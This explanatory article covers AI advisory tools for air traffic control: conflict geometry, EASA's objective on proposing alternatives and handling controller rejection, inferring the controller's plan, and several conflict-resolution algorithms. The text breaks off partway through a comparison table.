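# AI decision support in air traffic: proposing alternative solutions and handling operator rejection and override

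## Conflicts, clearances and the duty to offer an alternative

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them along their routes. Decision support is software that helps the people who run this service. Much of it predicts flight paths and warns of problems. An AI adviser also works out a solution and proposes it to the operator, who makes the decision and may already have a different solution in mind. The operator is usually a controller, but can also be a pilot, an airline dispatcher or a traffic manager. While the operator decides whether to accept, modify or reject the proposal, the aircraft keep moving at about eight miles a minute.

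### How a controller finds and solves a conflict

An en-route controller handles aircraft between the climb after departure and the approach, within a block of airspace called a sector. Two controllers often share a sector. The planning controller agrees in advance with controllers of neighbouring sectors where and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary. The tactical controller talks to the pilots and directs the traffic with clearances, which are instructions or permissions to fly a given heading, level, speed or route.

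*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how NATS, the British air navigation company, trains new controllers. Trainees learn to keep aircraft either at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, a rule called the separation minimum. They also learn to make traffic fail-safe, so that the minimum will still hold if they give no further instructions. This training gives controllers good reason not to aim for a separation only just above the minimum, such as 5.1 nautical miles.

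A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will come closer than the separation minimum. According to *Conflict Detection*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, controllers first look for aircraft at the same level. They then discard the pairs that plainly cannot meet and estimate how close each remaining pair will come. Climbing and descending aircraft need more checks because they may meet other traffic at any level on the way and may not reach their planned level before the edge of the sector.

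The closest point of approach is the smallest distance two aircraft will reach if they fly as predicted. In an example from SKYbrary, one aircraft is 100 nautical miles from the point where two routes cross and flies at 400 knots, so it arrives in 15 minutes. The other is 20 miles further back but 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile a minute and is 5 miles behind when the first aircraft crosses. The controller has to act because, although 5 miles looks just sufficient, the distance keeps shrinking after the crossing point.

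How much the distance shrinks depends on the angle between the tracks. According to SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry*, aircraft on tracks 120 degrees apart lose half their distance between the crossing point and the closest point of approach, so the controller needs 10 miles at the crossing point to end up with 5. At 150 degrees the controller needs 20 miles. For two aircraft at equal speed, the fraction that remains is cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between their directions of flight, and it falls to zero at 180 degrees. A change of timing therefore can't separate two aircraft that meet head-on, and they need a sideways or vertical offset.

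All of this depends on the look-ahead time, which is how far into the future the controller or the software predicts. SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* gives 20 minutes as an example for the tool that alerts the planning controller, who then decides whether to watch the pair of aircraft or act. The *Final Project Report* of a European project on conflict tools specified 20 to 30 minutes for the planning controller and defined a separate aid for the tactical controller. An earlier warning leaves more solutions open but is less certain, because strong winds change ground speeds and long climbs are hard to predict.

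The solutions themselves are few:

- **Level change.** This is often the easiest remedy, in the judgement of SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques* (2025), partly because the aircraft stays on its planned route and navigates for itself.
- **Vectoring.** The controller assigns a heading. For opposite-direction traffic a fairly small turn is often enough, according to the vectoring article in SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques*.
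- **Speed control.** It takes time to produce separation, so it suits conflicts that are still some way off, as SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* explains.
- **Direct routing.** The controller sends an aircraft straight to a later point on its route, sometimes together with a level change. Combinations of this sort usually add to the workload of the flight crew.

A controller's plan is often a sequence of such instructions, and software that processes only the first one misses the rest of the plan. In one example from SKYbrary's *The Area Controller*, an aircraft has to descend through the level of another aircraft 2,000 feet below it. The controller turns it 15 degrees to the right, clears it to descend once there is room, turns it again to fly parallel to the other aircraft, and finally lets it resume its own navigation.

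A "what-if" probe lets controllers test a clearance before issuing it by checking the resulting trajectory, called a trial plan, for conflicts. Sources differ on whether today's tools also suggest solutions. Carvell and colleagues write that operational tools identify conflicts and predict paths without suggesting what to do. SKYbrary describes a tactical tool, part of some control systems, that may include a suggested heading for one or both aircraft. Such suggestions therefore seem to exist, but they are far from standard.

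The controller sends the clearance to the cockpit by voice radio or datalink. Everyone in the sector shares one radio frequency, and the pilot reads the instruction back so the controller can catch mistakes. Datalink sends the instruction as text, which the crew reads and answers on a cockpit display. This reduces radio congestion, but replies take longer, so controllers give urgent instructions by voice.

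### The other people who decide

A pilot can decline a clearance if the aircraft cannot safely comply, for instance because it is too heavy to climb, and can deviate from it in an emergency. The pilot has seconds or minutes to decide. An airline dispatcher plans the route and fuel in the hours before departure, then follows the flight, with perhaps tens of minutes to consider a diversion or a new route around weather. Traffic managers deal with whole flows of aircraft. They compare the expected demand in each sector with what its controllers can handle, often hours ahead, and hold flights on the ground or reroute them where demand is too high.

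The consequences of rejecting a proposal depend on how much time is left. If a traffic manager rejects a reroute in the morning for a sector that will fill up at noon, the software can prepare another. A tactical controller who rejects a proposed heading may have five minutes left to issue a different one.

### EASA's objective HF-05

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in aviation. The paper is non-binding guidance for companies that expect to seek approval for such systems. Under HF-05, one of its human-factors objectives, a company should give its system the ability to "identify a suboptimal strategy and propose through argumentation an improved solution" in complex situations in normal operations. A corollary adds the ability to "process and act upon a proposal rejection from the end user", meaning the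 operator.

EASA's reason for this duty is that high workload and stress can fixate an operator on one solution, leaving too little capacity to consider others. The workload then stays at its peak, the chosen solution may create a harder situation later, and safety margins shrink. EASA adds that operators also work under targets that are difficult to manage in dense traffic, such as continuous descents, low fuel burn and fewer contrails. The argument is plausible, though EASA cites no experiment for it at this point, but the operators most likely to fixate also have the least attention to spare for a proposal.

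EASA describes how a company might meet the objective. The system monitors the traffic and the operator's actions and predicts the outcome of those actions. If its solution differs from the operator's, it proposes one or more alternatives and describes their outcomes in operational terms, such as time, workload, route miles flown and time at preferred altitude. The reasons behind the proposal should be available to the operator, who can then accept or reject it.

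The objective refers to a suboptimal strategy, but in the explanatory text a different strategy is enough to trigger the system, so a system that followed that text literally would interrupt a controller over trivial differences. EASA also does not weight the listed outcomes. If a route saves four miles but requires two extra radio calls from the controller, the designer has to decide which of the two outcomes makes a strategy suboptimal.

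HF-05 applies only to some AI advisory systems. EASA sorts AI systems into levels according to who decides, who acts and how much authority the operator keeps. Authority here means the ability to decide without the other party's approval. Three of the levels are relevant to proposals.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the operator | An example from EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, assistance | Supports the choice between options; the operator decides | Full | An assistant that offers an optimised route or diversion |
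| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions automatically under the operator's direction, with tasks divided in advance | Full | Conflict detection and resolution in air traffic management |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions itself under supervision, shares a picture of the situation and can redistribute tasks in real time | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with one human pilot |

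In a control room, the level depends on who sends the clearance. A system that displays a heading for the controller to read out over the radio is Level 1B. If the controller approves the heading and the system transmits it, the system is Level 2A. At Level 2B, the system could choose and transmit certain clearances itself while the controller watches and can step in. A later summary that EASA (2026) prepared for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific adds a Level 0 for automation with no link to decisions and keeps the broad meaning of Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent.

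EASA says it wrote its objectives on human-AI teaming, including HF-05, for Level 2B, but its own example of conflict resolution is Level 2A. The duty to argue for a better solution and handle a refusal therefore does not formally apply to the most obvious use of AI in a control centre, or to the simpler Level 1B adviser. Developers can still adopt it at those levels. Controllers can fixate on a plan whatever the level of the software they use, and they will also refuse suggestions from a display that only offers headings.

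The corollary is the least developed part of HF-05. EASA's explanation ends when the operator accepts or rejects the proposal, and it gives assessors no measure of how well the system handled a rejection. It does not limit how often the system may repeat a proposal or require it to check the operator's own plan for conflicts after the refusal. A system that only erases the proposal from the screen has arguably processed the rejection and acted upon it. So has a system that adopts the operator's plan, recalculates the surrounding traffic and alerts the operator only if a new conflict appears, but this second system is much safer. HF-06, the neighbouring objective for abnormal situations, goes somewhat further, since under its corollary the system should act upon arguments that the operator shares. Under HF-05 the operator may refuse without giving a reason, and a busy controller usually will.

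### Rejection and override

EASA uses "override" in its definitions of the levels and "rejection" in HF-05. An operator rejects a proposal that nobody has carried out, so the aircraft flies on as before and the original conflict remains. An override countermands something that the system is doing, has ordered or would do by itself. In EASA's example, a pilot breaks off a landing although the automatic system has decided to continue.

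If a system has sent a turn by datalink and the crew has begun it, a controller who disagrees cannot restore the earlier situation by cancelling the instruction. The aircraft is on a new heading, the crew has to understand a second instruction that contradicts the first, and time has been lost. An override therefore needs a safe way out of an action already under way. A rejection also needs a safe next step, even though no action has been taken, and this is easy to overlook because nothing on the screen has changed.

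### Two aircraft head-on

In a simple example of these steps, two airliners fly towards each other at the same level, 120 nautical miles apart, each at a ground speed of 480 knots. They close at 16 nautical miles a minute and would meet in seven and a half minutes. Other traffic occupies the levels above and below, so the controller cannot solve the conflict with a climb or descent. The sector is also busy enough to count as a complex situation as EASA defines it.

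The controller plans to turn one of the aircraft by 10 degrees. The system ranks a 5-degree turn higher, but only because the smaller turn scores better on the criteria its designers chose. If the aircraft turns at once, either turn keeps the pair outside the 5-mile minimum, though the 5-degree turn does so narrowly and the 10-degree turn by a wide margin. Controllers often turn both aircraft when the tracks are opposite, but this example turns only one so that the controller and the system differ only on the size of the turn.

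Both choices are reasonable. The smaller turn means a shorter detour, while the larger one allows for a slow reply from the crew or an error in the wind forecast and fits the fail-safe habit that controllers learn in training. However, each minute spent arguing uses up 16 miles of the gap between the aircraft, and a small turn needs a long gap to work.

The system first has to detect that the controller intends a 10-degree turn, from an entry or from the controller's actions, and compare that plan with its own. It then has to compute alternatives that are safe and different enough to be worth showing, and state how each would change delay, distance, fuel and workload. Next, it has to determine when to present a proposal, how to justify it, and how closely it should match the controller's own way of working. If the controller rejects the proposal, the system has to continue safely with the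 10-degree turn as the plan, unless so little time remains that yielding to the controller would be dangerous. Once the aircraft have passed, the system may learn from the rejection, and evaluators and regulators can use it to judge whether the controller and the software did better together than the controller would have done alone.

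## Working out the operator's plan and comparing it with the system's

A controller can decide on a 10-degree turn without entering it into the system, so before the system can compare that plan with its own, the controller has to enter it or the software has to infer it from the controller's actions. Entered plans are precise, but controllers often enter them late or not at all. Inference takes no effort from the controller but can produce the wrong plan. The problem is smaller for dispatchers and traffic managers, who enter whole routes as a normal part of their work.

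### Plans that the controller enters

A trial plan is the most direct kind of entry. *Probe (What-if) Controller Tool* describes an example interface where the left mouse button enters a clearance and the right button tests it. Controllers also test options to rule them out, so a trial plan is weaker evidence of intention than an entered clearance. If the system displayed an objection to every trial plan, the objection would often concern an option the controller was about to drop.

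Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005), in *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, report on 48 hours of observation in four American control centres that used a conflict probe called URET. According to the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, URET predicts trajectories from flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and tracking data, and it offers trial planning. The 192 controllers used its route evaluation unprompted 24 times, about once every two hours. The observers never saw a controller who was working a sector alone use route evaluation.

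Missing entries also made the predictions less accurate. As traffic grew, controllers put more aircraft on temporary headings, intending to return them to their routes later, and entered fewer updates. URET then raised alerts about conflicts that the controllers intended to prevent. The study is two decades old and URET's interface was clumsy, but any adviser that relies on controllers' entries would have the same problem. Its information about the controller's plan would be poorest in the busy, complex situations for which EASA wrote HF-05.

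Controllers also make the opposite error, entering a change in the system without telling the pilot. Corker and colleagues saw this happen three times, because the display gave the impression that the job was complete. A decision support system would then evaluate a turn that the pilot had not been told to make. Comparing entries with what the aircraft does catches some of these cases. De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, report that the Maastricht centre, which handles high-level traffic over the Benelux countries and part of Germany, has a label beside each aircraft that shows when it is not climbing or descending as instructed or has left its cleared route.

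Controllers can also state in advance which aircraft they prefer to move, or which manoeuvre or route they prefer to use. Some American centres let controllers store preferred routes and assign one with a single click, which was popular because it saved work. But a stored preference suits a typical day and may not suit the weather on a given day.

### Plans that the system infers

Working out an operator's plan starts with a model of how the operator works. NASA's *Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS)* uses a model of the preferred way to control a system to predict what the operator should do next in the current situation, then compares each action with the prediction. It is designed to detect deviations from correct operation. This makes it a risky basis for an adviser, because an unusual but sound solution also looks like a deviation.

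De Rooij and colleagues modelled the steps by which controllers find and solve conflicts, mainly by watching two controllers for two hours each. In their model, controllers first try a routine solution from memory and devise a new one only if no routine solution is acceptable. Under high workload, they tend to take the first acceptable solution and add a larger buffer. A system could use this to predict that a busy controller with a head-on pair is probably planning a 10-degree turn rather than a 5-degree one.

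Inaction is harder to interpret. The model includes a "wait and see" step, in which the controller leaves a distant conflict alone because wind or clearances to other aircraft may remove it. From outside, this looks the same as not having noticed the conflict. The controller's actions on the display can help distinguish the two. When a Maastricht controller uses a tool that calculates the closest approach of two aircraft, the pair stays on a list until the controller cancels it, so the system has a record that the controller looked at them, but not of any solution the controller has planned.

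Controllers also differ in how they handle the same conflict. In *Mapping the Decision-Making Process of Conflict Detection and Resolution in En-Route Control*, Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues gave 13 Swedish controllers a simple conflict in which two aircraft crossed at right angles at the same level, with other traffic 1,000 feet above and below. Each controller then commented on a replay of their own eye movements, because eye movements alone do not show what a controller intends. The controllers differed widely in the information they used, their timing and the solution they chose, so a model of the average controller will often be wrong about a particular one.

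Eye movements can improve a guess at an operator's plan. In *Encoding decisions and expertise in the operator's eyes* (Causse, Lancelot and colleagues, 2019), 22 students and researchers accepted or corrected taxi routes at a simulated Paris airport. The software's later suggestions became more accurate when it learned from these decisions, and improved further when it also gave extra weight to the data that participants had looked at longest. However, the participants were applying four printed rules, and controllers have far more freedom. The gaze data showed which information mattered to a decision but did not reveal the whole plan.

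The clearance spoken over the radio would be better evidence of the controller's plan, but it comes late. By then the pilot may already be turning, and a different solution would require a second instruction. Speech recognition and eye tracking are also rare at controllers' working positions, according to the thesis *Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions* (2026). For now, most inference has to rely on keyboard and mouse actions.

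A series of clearances can also suggest a plan that does not exist. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a software agent, Hawk, that plans only its next clearance, but controllers can still judge from its past clearances whether its behaviour is consistent with having a plan. Software that interprets a controller's clearances could similarly attribute a complete plan to someone who has decided only the next step. A cautious system would therefore keep several candidate plans, each with a probability, and drop those that the controller's actions rule out.

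### Predicting both plans with the same model

Once the system has a plan to work with, it has to fill in the missing steps. A heading usually needs a later clearance that brings the aircraft back to its route, and the controller may not have decided when to give it. The system should complete both plans by the same rule, or it will compare a full detour with a partial one. It should also start both from the same positions and use the same trajectory model for both, because two models can make identical plans look different.

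Next, the system checks whether each plan keeps the aircraft separated from the one it conflicts with and from any others that could get in the way. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* calls these the "relevant aircraft", meaning the traffic that materially constrains a safe and efficient plan for a given aircraft.

If the two head-on aircraft are D miles apart when one of them turns by an angle θ, and both fly at the same speed, their closest approach is D × sin(θ/2). At 120 nautical miles, a 5-degree turn gives 5.2 miles and a 10-degree turn gives 10.5.

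These figures assume that the aircraft turns immediately. *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction*, by Chen, Ren and colleagues, accounts for the delay that always occurs while the controller reviews the solution and passes it to the crew. Based on earlier measurements, it uses averages of 2.3 seconds for the decision and 9.9 seconds for the communication, with upper limits of 2.8 and 17.7 seconds. These delays matter because the gap between the head-on pair shrinks by more than a quarter of a mile every second. Wind matters too, because an unforecast crosswind of about 8 knots can push the turning aircraft one degree back towards its old track, while the other aircraft, which is still navigating for itself, corrects for the wind.

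| Assumption | Closest approach after a 5-degree turn | Closest approach after a 10-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate turn, wind as forecast | 5.2 miles | 10.5 miles |
| Average delay (12 seconds) | 5.1 miles | 10.2 miles |
| Long delay (20.5 seconds) | Just under 5 miles | 10.0 miles |
| Immediate turn, 8-knot crosswind error | 4.2 miles | 9.4 miles |

The system's preferred turn therefore fails the separation check in two of the four cases, both of them ordinary. The controller's turn passes in all four, and would still give 5 miles of separation if the aircraft turned almost four minutes late. A controller who has to weigh two plans would also probably need more than 2.3 seconds to decide.

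Plans that involve a climb also need a range of climb rates. An aircraft climbing 4,000 feet takes two minutes at 2,000 feet a minute but four minutes at 1,000 feet a minute, and a head-on pair closes by 32 miles in the two extra minutes. Ground speed also changes during the climb as the aircraft passes through different winds.

The system can simulate both plans under many combinations of wind, delay and climb rate, but it should use the same combinations for both. Errors that affect both plans equally then cancel out when the results are compared. If the system simulated one plan with a headwind and the other with a tailwind, the difference in results would come mostly from the wind.

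Chen and colleagues' method predicts what happens if an aircraft turns early, late or not at all at either of two turning points, and it updates the prediction every five seconds. It also prefers turning points with plenty of conflict-free space around them. In simulations of a very busy sector, with 160 flights an hour, it solved up to 24.3% fewer conflicts than a version that ignored the time controllers and pilots need to act, but that version relied on instructions that nobody could have delivered in time. At 60 flights an hour, twice the highest density they cite from real operations, the full method still solved every conflict. The simulated aircraft flew at constant speed on a single level, so these results do not cover wind or climbs.

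Comparing outcomes makes sense only after that. If the aircraft returns to its route at the same angle after passing the other one, the 5-degree plan adds about half a mile to its flight and the 10-degree plan about 1.8 miles. The system's solution saves 1.4 miles, or ten seconds.

### Measuring the difference

EASA does not specify how far two plans must differ before the system proposes an alternative. A usable measure compares them on six points. The table applies this measure to the head-on pair, assuming both plans turn the eastbound aircraft right.

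| Point of comparison | Controller's plan | System's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that moves | Eastbound | Eastbound |
| Dimension | Heading | Heading |
| Direction | Right | Right |
| Size | 10 degrees | 5 degrees |
| Start | At once | At once |
| Closest approach | 10.5 miles | 5.2 miles |

If the two plans differ in aircraft, dimension or direction, the controller would have to rethink the conflict and speak to a different pilot or give a different kind of instruction. Differences in the manoeuvre's size, its start and the closest approach are matters of degree, and the system should ignore any smaller than its own prediction error. If a plan has several clearances, the system has to compare them one by one, including the turn back to the route.

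Adding the six points into a single score would hide what matters here. The two plans agree on almost everything, but one leaves half as much distance between the aircraft as the other. Turning the westbound aircraft by 10 degrees instead would count as a large difference, even though the closest approach would be the same.

### When a difference deserves an interruption

URET alerted controllers too often. It raised between 8 and 24 alerts an hour, and in 48 hours Corker and colleagues saw controllers examine eight of them, or roughly one in 50 at best. The controllers blamed false alarms. They would probably have even less patience with unrequested proposals for improvements.

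A simple rule is to interrupt only if

p × G − k × σ > C

Here G is the expected gain from the system's plan, p is the probability that the system has identified the controller's plan correctly, and σ is the standard deviation of the gain across the simulated cases. The designers choose k, which sets how much allowance the system makes for prediction error, and C, the penalty for taking up the controller's attention, in the same unit as the gain. The rule applies only to alternatives that have passed the separation check with a margin for delay and wind.

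The 5-degree turn has not passed, so the system should not propose it. Even if it had passed, the turn would save ten seconds of flight time, or eight with p at 0.8. Proposing it would then be worthwhile only if interrupting a busy controller did less harm than delaying one flight by eight seconds.

Now suppose the controller plans 5 degrees and the system prefers 10. The six-point comparison gives the same difference, but this time the interruption is justified, because an ordinary delay would take the controller's plan below the separation minimum. That kind of risk should trigger a warning regardless of how the plans compare in miles and seconds. To decide whether to interrupt, the system therefore has to check which plan risks losing separation, not just how much the plans differ.

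C, the burden of reading a proposal, is the hardest number to set. Chen and colleagues assume that a controller can do only one thing at a time, and they schedule each decision and call in a free slot. In their simulations, these reserved slots took up as much as 79.8% of the controller's time. If a controller can do only one thing at a time, C depends on what the controller would otherwise be doing, and it should rise steeply as free slots disappear.

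A single threshold would also make proposals repeatedly appear and disappear as the predictions change every few seconds. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) address this problem in CODA, a research assistant that takes over routine tasks when controllers are busy. CODA increases its help only after a demand score has stayed above a limit for a set time, and reduces it only after the score has stayed below a lower limit. CODA does not handle conflict resolution, and the paper reports a design and workshops with controllers, not measured effects. The same rule would suit proposals if the waiting time is short compared with the time left before the conflict.

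### Information that only the operator has

The main objection to comparing the two plans is that the controller's may look worse only because the system lacks a fact, so even a correct comparison can lead to bad advice. The pilot may have asked to avoid turbulence on the left, or the next sector may have phoned to say it cannot accept the aircraft at a certain level. Pham, Ali and colleagues, in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, give newer information as a reason for a controller to override a suggested route.

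The objection is strongest when the calculated gain is very large. Experienced controllers seldom choose a plan that adds ten minutes without a reason, so a gain of that size is also a sign that the model is missing something. A system that ranked differences by gain alone would show these cases first. When the gain is implausibly large, it makes more sense for the system to ask whether a restriction applies than to recommend a change.

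Some of the missing facts can reach the system without extra work for the controller. Requests and agreements sent by datalink or electronic coordination are already digital, and speech recognition could add those made by radio. CODA instead leaves a task to the controller when negotiations with another sector are unresolved or when the system has no data on a local restriction. This works only if the system has some sign that information is missing, and it usually has no record of phone calls.

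The controller then has to supply the missing fact. EASA expects developers to let the user change the system's representation of the situation on request, under its objective on shared situation awareness (HF-03). The controller could do this with a single click that marks a level as unavailable or a turn as requested by the pilot. The system would then recalculate both plans under the new restriction, and its objection would often disappear.

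When the controller's own plan leads to a predicted loss of separation, the system should warn them even if it may lack a relevant fact. For example, the next sector may have agreed by phone to climb the other aircraft. The warning would then be false, but the system cannot distinguish this case from an oversight. Pham and colleagues suggest neutral wording or a subtle visual cue for such warnings, so that they do little harm when the controller has already dealt with the conflict.

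## Computing alternatives that are safe and different

If the controller's plan leads to a loss of separation, or is much slower than necessary, the system has to find other solutions. These should differ from the controller's plan and from one another, because three versions of the same turn leave the controller little to choose from. Researchers have worked mostly on finding one safe solution quickly, so a designer who wants several has to adapt existing algorithms.

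### Trying manoeuvres one at a time

The oldest approach works much like a controller testing trial plans. Erzberger, in *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control*, described a resolver for the Advanced Airspace Concept, a NASA design in which software would send solutions straight to the aircraft by datalink, without a controller's approval. The resolver starts from a predicted conflict, the flight plans, positions and speeds of both aircraft, and a list of manoeuvres that weather or airspace boundaries rule out. It then works in four steps:

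1. Match the conflict to one of 12 types and rank the manoeuvres that suit it.
2. Sketch a simple trajectory for the top-ranked manoeuvre, including the return to the route.
3. Compute the full trajectory from models of the aircraft and the wind.
4. Check it for conflicts with all other traffic and, if it fails, go back to step 2 with the next manoeuvre.

The last step is necessary because the solution to one conflict often creates another with a third aircraft. In simulations with about three times the traffic of 2005, roughly two trial manoeuvres per en-route conflict failed for this reason, and six per conflict between arrivals.

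This first version stopped as soon as it had one solution. Controllers and pilots who used it in simulations wanted to choose between turns, level changes and speed changes. Erzberger, Lauderdale and Chu, in *Automated Conflict Resolution, Arrival Management and Weather Avoidance for ATM*, therefore extended the search to every type of manoeuvre for both aircraft. The search now runs about 128 trial plans and can produce up to 15 solutions. The resolver recommends the one with the least delay, subject to rules such as not moving an aircraft that has recently manoeuvred for another conflict. It usually recommends a direct route to a later waypoint because that saves time.

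*Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach in a tool for AWARE, a European research assistant. In the paper's worked example, with a conflict two minutes away, the tool tested nine manoeuvres and rejected seven, six of them because of the same third aircraft. The remaining two both sent the same aircraft directly to a later waypoint and needed the next sector's agreement, which is hard to arrange in two minutes. Controllers who tried the tool said that they resort to larger heading changes or level changes when time is short, but the tool does not compute headings, and a resolver of this type can only find manoeuvres that are on its list.

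### Searching a map of conflict-free positions

*Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) starts from the positions that an aircraft can safely reach. Its algorithm uses the aircraft's position, heading, speed and destination, the planned paths of other aircraft, and any no-fly zones. It lays a grid of 5-mile cells over the sector as candidates for the next turning point, then removes each cell where flying there would delay the aircraft by more than five minutes, require a turn of more than 60 degrees, make the leg shorter than 10 miles, or lead through a no-fly zone or into a conflict. The remaining cells are the solution space.

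The algorithm then extends the route with A*, a standard route-finding method. For each reachable cell, A* adds the flying time so far to the time a direct flight to the destination would take, and continues from the cell with the lowest total. The algorithm computes a new solution space at that cell and repeats the process until the route reaches the destination. The output is a route with up to five turning points.

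Most of the computation goes into checking every cell against every other aircraft. The fastest version of the algorithm instead calculates the zones where changing heading would cause a conflict and treats them as walls that hide whatever is behind them. Drawing these zones on the display can also show controllers why a route is unavailable. Since 2024, the Maastricht centre has used a related display that shows controllers the conflict-free options and leaves the choice to them.

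The search can miss a route that exists because it keeps only the quickest way of reaching each cell, although an aircraft that arrived from another direction, or a few minutes later, might have a clear path onward. It also assumes a single flight level, constant speed and perfect predictions, so a controller would need to add a buffer to the separation minimum. Allowing only one turning point lowers the success rate considerably in dense traffic, which suggests that some conflicts need more instructions than a simple adviser would offer.

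### Backtracking through standard strategies

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, part of the British research programme Project Bluebird. Mallard works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side, which reduces the problem to choosing lanes, levels and speeds.

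Mallard begins with the most efficient plan for every aircraft in the sector or due within 15 minutes. It simulates up to an hour of traffic, and is also designed to simulate versions with different winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. It then takes the earliest conflict, classifies it by the aircraft's vertical movement, directions and relative speed, and tries a ranked list of strategies that controllers use. For a head-on pair, it can move each aircraft into the lane on its own left, which puts them 7 miles apart.

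After each change, Mallard simulates the whole sector again. If a conflict remains, it applies a strategy to that conflict too, up to three changes in a row. If the third change still leaves a conflict, Mallard undoes it and tries the next strategy. Five strategies per conflict give up to 125 combinations, but a rule against reversing an earlier change removes many of them. The search ends at the first plan that is safe for everyone.

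A designer who wanted alternatives from Mallard would have to let the search continue or rerun it without the strategy that succeeded. Mallard's solutions often move both aircraft, and sometimes a third to make room. A controller who accepts only part of a solution has a plan that the simulation never tested, so the system would have to check that part on its own. Mallard handles conflicts in pairs, and Kent and colleagues expect that dense clusters of aircraft may exceed its abilities.

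### Optimising for delay and robustness

Chen and colleagues developed their method as part of the European HYPERSOLVER project. It reserves time for the controller's decisions and radio calls. The method searches for the pair of turning points with the lowest score, which is the delay in seconds minus 50 times a robustness index. The index counts the rings of conflict-free grid cells around the second turning point. With 5-mile cells, an index of 2 means the turning point could shift two cells in any direction and still be safe.

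In effect, the method accepts up to 50 seconds of extra delay for each additional ring of clear space. Average delays in the simulations never exceeded 35 seconds, so this weighting strongly favors robustness over shorter delays. A controller who normally leaves generous margins would probably agree with it, but an airline might not.

For each aircraft, the method first searches the whole grid. At the next update, five seconds later, it searches only near its previous solution and repeats the full search if it finds nothing there. This reduces computing time and probably also stops the proposal from jumping around the screen.

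The method's main weakness for an advisory tool is its order of priority. Each aircraft avoids only those that entered the sector before it, so the method never produces a solution that moves the earlier aircraft, even when this would be the best alternative. Zou and colleagues also plan for one aircraft at a time and treat those already planned as fixed obstacles. A designer could find solutions that move the earlier aircraft by reversing the order for the conflicting pair and running the search again.

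### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error in simulated traffic, guided by rewards for good outcomes. In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model whose input is the state of one aircraft and its three nearest neighbours. At each step the model selects one of 27 combinations of heading, speed and level actions, with three options for each.

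Li and colleagues point out that most such models converge on one type of manoeuvre even when others work equally well. The three highest-ranked actions from one of these models would probably be small variations on the same manoeuvre. Their own model uses diffusion, a technique better known from image generators. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. Different noise can lead to different actions, so the model can retain several good manoeuvres for the same conflict.

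That is useful for an adviser, but the model selects only the next action, so other software would have to simulate the following steps before a controller could judge the whole plan. Kent and colleagues add that learned models are hard to verify and tend to issue a stream of tiny adjustments, which would overload the pilots. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) addresses the stream of adjustments by merging many small actions into a single instruction. A trained model still gives no guarantee in any particular case, so its output needs the same conflict check as any other trial plan.

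### How well the methods did

| Source | Test traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erzberger | One day over Cleveland, from 7,000 flights to a simulated 26,000 | Solved all conflicts involving en-route traffic and 90–99% of those between arrivals |
| Pérez-Castán and colleagues | One worked conflict in recorded traffic with altered entry times | Two valid solutions in 1–2 seconds |
| Zou and colleagues, fastest version | 2 to 20 aircraft on one level in a Dutch sector, 100 random scenarios for each number | 98.5% of aircraft found a safe path, in 3.7 milliseconds on average |
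| Zou and colleagues, most accurate version | The same | 99.7%, in 12.5 milliseconds |
| Kent and colleagues | A few basic training scenarios | Solved conflicts without creating new ones; no success rate or run time reported |
| Chen and colleagues | 40 to 160 flights an hour on one level | Solved every conflict at 60 flights an hour; at most 1.68 seconds per update |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated en-route traffic | 94.1% success at the highest density, with about 59% fewer near mid-air collisions than the next-best method |

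These percentages can't be used to rank the methods because they measure different things. Erzberger counted conflicts, while Zou and colleagues counted aircraft, including those whose direct route was clear from the start, which raises the success rate. Erzberger's resolver could also change aircraft's flight levels, while the methods of Zou and Chen could only turn aircraft, which makes the task much harder in dense traffic.

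Speed is no longer a serious obstacle to computing several solutions, because even the slowest run time in the table is short compared with the minutes that usually remain before a conflict. The success rates are less informative about whether a system would find several. A conflict counts as solved if one solution exists, but a controller who has already thought of that solution needs a second.

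### From many solutions to a short list

The usual first step is to discard any solution that is dominated by another, meaning that the other is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This relation is called Pareto dominance, and the remaining solutions form the Pareto front.

The head-on pair shows what this step does and does not achieve. Erzberger and colleagues add 2 miles to the separation minimum to allow for prediction errors. With that buffer, the smallest whole-degree turn that passes is 7 degrees. Suppose that other traffic rules out a left turn by the eastbound aircraft and that the westbound aircraft would have to turn by at least 15 degrees to avoid a third one. The system might then find these solutions:

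| Solution | Extra distance | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound turns right 7 degrees at once | 0.9 miles | 7.3 miles |
| Eastbound turns right 8 degrees at once | 1.2 miles | 8.4 miles |
| Eastbound turns right 9 degrees at once | 1.5 miles | 9.4 miles |
| Eastbound turns right 10 degrees after one minute | 1.6 miles | 9.1 miles |
| Westbound turns right 15 degrees at once | 4.1 miles | 15.7 miles |

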